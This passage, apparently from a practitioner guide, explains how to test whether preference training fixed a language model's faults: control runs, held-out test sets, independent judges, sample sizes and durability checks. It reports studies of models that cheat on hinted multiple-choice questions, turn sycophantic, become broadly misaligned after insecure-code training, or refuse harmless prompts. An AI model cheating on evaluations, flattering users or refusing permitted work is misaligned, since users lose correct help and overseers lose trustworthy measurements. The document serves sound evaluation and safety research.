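Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows why the comparison model should have had similar training. He fine-tuned small open models on 6,000 medical answers and varied only the share that was subtly harmful. One model refused 87% of harmful requests before training, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. A comparison with the untouched model alone would have blamed the harmful advice for the whole fall. (The test had only 35 requests, so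 the first drop could be chance.)

The SFT run can also help identify the cause of side effects. Pan and colleagues ran SFT and DPO with the same chosen answers from the smaller of their two datasets. Scores for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 71.5 with SFT and to 71.8 with DPO, so the drop came mainly from the chosen answers.

One run of each kind may not be enough. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, ran DPO twice on a Llama model with the same pairs but differently ordered data files. One run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. The training software reshuffled the data, so the file order may not be the cause. A team should repeat at least the two DPO runs with different random seeds before it attributes any improvement or harm to the flagged pairs.

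### Test sets

A basic set of tests uses only prompts kept out of training and covers the following:

| Test | How to build it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged fault, new wording | Rewrite held-out flagged prompts | Responses with the fault |
| Flagged fault, new settings | Move the fault to long conversations, other languages or tool use | Responses and actions with the fault |
| Harmless look-alikes | Change the harmful detail and keep the rest | Refusals and needlessly vague answers |
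| Harmful requests | Use requests the policy clearly forbids | Harmful content, even after a refusal |
| Sycophancy | Ask a question with and without a user's wrong opinion | Correct answers that change to match the user |
| Factual accuracy | Use questions with known answers from the product's subject | False claims and admissions of uncertainty, counted separately |
| Length | Reuse the responses from all the other tests | Median length, and quality at similar lengths |

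Tests in new settings should cover every mode users can choose. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data with 75% harmful answers, gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering and on 42% with reasoning switched off. An operator might switch reasoning off to save money, and a test in the default mode would have missed the problem.

Refusal rates can also depend on how a prompt is written. Zbib and colleagues trained five models with refusals in Modern Standard Arabic, and the selected versions refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in a test written mostly in standard Arabic. On a smaller set in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, they refused between 35% and 89%.

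A public test such as XSTest is a useful supplement to the team's own look-alike prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest as 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests, plus 200 unsafe ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated on one over-refusal benchmark and refuse heavily on another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests refusals inside and outside the topic of its training data, which helps to show whether a correction has changed refusals it was not meant to change.

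A team can test for sycophancy by adapting a measure from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, then counted how many correct answers switched to the hinted one. Some hints claimed that an expert had given the answer, and others imitated grading code. Two ordinary models switched on 26% and 20% of the questions they had answered correctly, so a team needs its starting model's rate as a baseline. In a chatbot test, the hint could be a user stating the wrong answer.

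A general preference score can't replace these tests. When Pan and colleagues used low-quality chosen responses from the smaller dataset, the AlpacaEval 2 score still rose from 12.7 to 15.2, while the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.5.

### Judges that did not supply the labels

Kaplan points out that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. Training on that judge's labels can change those errors, so the team should not rely only on the raters and classifiers that labelled the pairs. It also needs an independent monitor and people who check facts or run code.

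He and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward models during training and to judge them afterwards, so they repeated the assessment with three other judges. For a model corrected with SFT, the share of responses judged misaligned ranged from about 4% to 12% across judges. Before any further training, all the judges ranked the main correction methods in the same order. Rankings may therefore be more dependable than rates, and the team should use the same judges for every model.

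A team should also have people label a few hundred responses without knowing which model wrote them. Zbib and colleagues compared an automatic judge's labels with human labels on a sample of 300 responses. By the automatic labels, models refused 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones. Human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%, so the automatic judge had made the models look better on both measures.

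### How many prompts to use

Suppose the starting model fails on 2% of prompts and the team wants to detect a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model answers different prompts, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

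With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives about 1,140. Smaller changes require far more prompts:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

A test using Kaplan's 35 harmful requests can't reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points, so it can reveal a severe loss of safety but can't rule out a moderate one.

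Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more sensitive, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose both models fail on 1% of prompts, only the old one fails on another 1%, and only the new one fails on another 3%. The failure rates are still 2% and 4%, but comparing the models prompt by prompt takes only about 780 prompts to detect the difference.

Rewording prompts can make a test set seem larger than it is. If a model responds almost identically to six versions of a question, 1,140 prompts provide little more information than 190 questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. The team should therefore count only the original questions.

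Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the variance of the test results, up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier, since this can change the behaviour being tested.

A model that shows no failures in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate near 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing them all. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such trials.

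The failure rate may have changed even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The team can set the largest acceptable rise in advance and require the 90% confidence interval for the change to stay below it. If two models each fail on 2% of 1,140 separate prompts, that interval runs from about −1 to +1 percentage point. This rules out a 2-point rise with reasonable confidence, but not a half-point rise.

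Testing many differences raises the risk of a false alarm. Four models allow six comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 26%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that claims about which model ranked higher were supported only after the analysis accounted for both shared questions and multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. A team can choose three comparisons in advance and test each at the 1.7% level, which raises the number of prompts needed in the first example from 1,140 to about 1,520.

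### Measuring refusals

The effect of DPO on refusals varies widely between models. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three models on examples of questions that an image doesn't contain enough information to answer. They then tested the models on 900 new questions of this kind, where declining to answer is correct:

| Model | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO | Mixed responses after DPO |
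|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.4% | 2.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 31.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 88.7% | 24.1% |

A mixed response contains both refusal language and an attempt to answer. Mixing was recorded separately from each response's main label, so some responses labeled as refusals may also be mixed, and Qwen's share of clean refusals could be as low as 65%. None of the models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but these requests were easy and did not resemble the unanswerable questions. The percentages do not carry over to safety training because the questions were unanswerable rather than harmful.

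Zbib and colleagues tested text models on harmful and harmless prompts. Their DPO data included pairs with a refusal chosen over a harmful answer and others with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal. The table shows refusal rates before and after DPO:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
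| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

Three models refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts, and Llama refused more of both. Whether either change is an improvement depends on the product, so the team should set its limits first. Among the configurations that Zbib and colleagues tested, raising the minimum refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased the refusal rate for harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points. One model had no configuration that reached 95%.

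A refusal count doesn't show what the other responses contain. People examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and classed 25 as harmful, 9 as mixed, 6 as confused or irrelevant, and 4 as safe redirections. A response to a harmless prompt can also be unhelpful without being a refusal. Before DPO, the Hausa model in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* refused fewer than half of the harmless prompts but was helpful only 18% of the time.

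Reviewers should label each response as an answer, a safe partial answer, a clean refusal, a mixed response or a confused one, and separately mark any harmful content. Human review is most valuable for the harmful content. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the correlation between two automatic judges was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance.

### Whether the correction lasts

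A corrected model can pass every test and still lose the correction in its next round of training. He et al. assess corrections by three criteria: how much they reduce the fault at first, whether it stays low after further training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. They built two deliberately faulty models to test corrections against these criteria.

One model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint to a wrong answer. The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful responses to many kinds of unrelated prompts. The researchers corrected both with SFT, with GRPO and with their own method, PEARL, which starts some training responses partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering.

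These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which cheated 70.3% of the time before correction:

| Correction | Immediately afterwards | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column matters most for ordinary development, because the rate roughly doubled even though the reasoning examples contained no cheating. On a smaller Qwen model, all three methods had rates of 4% to 5% after reasoning training. SFT had a lower rate than PEARL on that model after training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

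The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned responses 29.5% of the time before correction. The researchers later trained the corrected versions on more insecure code, and did the same to the original model, which had never had the fault:

| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Corrected with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
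| Corrected with GRPO, after a short SFT stage | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with PEARL, after a short SFT stage | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The model corrected with SFT became misaligned again, but more slowly than the original model had. Training the corrected model on unrelated reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back.

The third criterion detects corrections that work by damaging the model. Gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of bad examples, cut the small Qwen model's cheating rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

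The study did not test DPO. Like SFT, DPO on a fixed dataset gives a model no practice at recovering from its own bad starts, so its corrections may be similarly fragile, but that is a guess. A team can find out by fine-tuning a copy of its DPO model on the data it plans to use next, then repeating the tests. Fine-tuning a second copy on a few hundred flagged responses shows how easily the fault returns. The team should compare each copy with the starting model after the same extra training, and should release neither copy.

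### From a failed test to its cause

The comparison runs usually narrow a failure down to a few kinds of pair. If the model refuses needlessly, stock refusal phrases in the training pairs are worth checking early. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that standard refusal statements in safety data made models rely on superficial wording, and that training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a similar level.

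Gaps in the data can matter just as much. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 DPO pairs that Neuwinger and colleagues built for Apertus came from harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of them. Several of the causes below can produce the same symptom, so they are starting points for an investigation.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the data | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The fault disappears in familiar prompts but remains in new ones | The flagged prompts are too alike | Group the failures by wording, language, task and reasoning setting |
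| The model refuses more harmless look-alikes | Many chosen refusals, few helpful look-alikes, or stock refusal phrases | Compare the two DPO runs, then count refusals on each side of the pairs |
| The model answers more harmful requests | Pairs of similar refusals, or correct refusals labelled as rejected | Read every pair with a refusal on the rejected side |
| Harmful answers stay as common as before | Too few pairs with a harmful rejected response | Count the pairs for each kind of harm |
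| The model refuses and then answers anyway | Chosen responses that do the same | Search the chosen responses for refusal phrases followed by an answer |
| The model agrees with users' mistakes | Labels that reward approval | Check accuracy in pairs where the user states an opinion |
| Confident errors increase | Raters who could not check the facts | Have experts check a sample of chosen responses |
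| Responses become longer or gain headings and emojis | Chosen responses with more of these features | Compare both sides of the pairs, separately for each source |
| Responses become repetitive or strange | Near-identical pairs, or negatives the model would rarely write | Compare the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses |
| SFT on the chosen responses works as well as DPO | Rejected responses that add little information | Try negatives from the current model, or keep the SFT model |
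| The flag rate falls but independent judges see no improvement | Labels with a shared blind spot | Read the responses on which the judges disagree |
| The fault returns after later training | New data that contains the fault, or a correction that covered too few cases | Search the new data, then give the starting model the same training |
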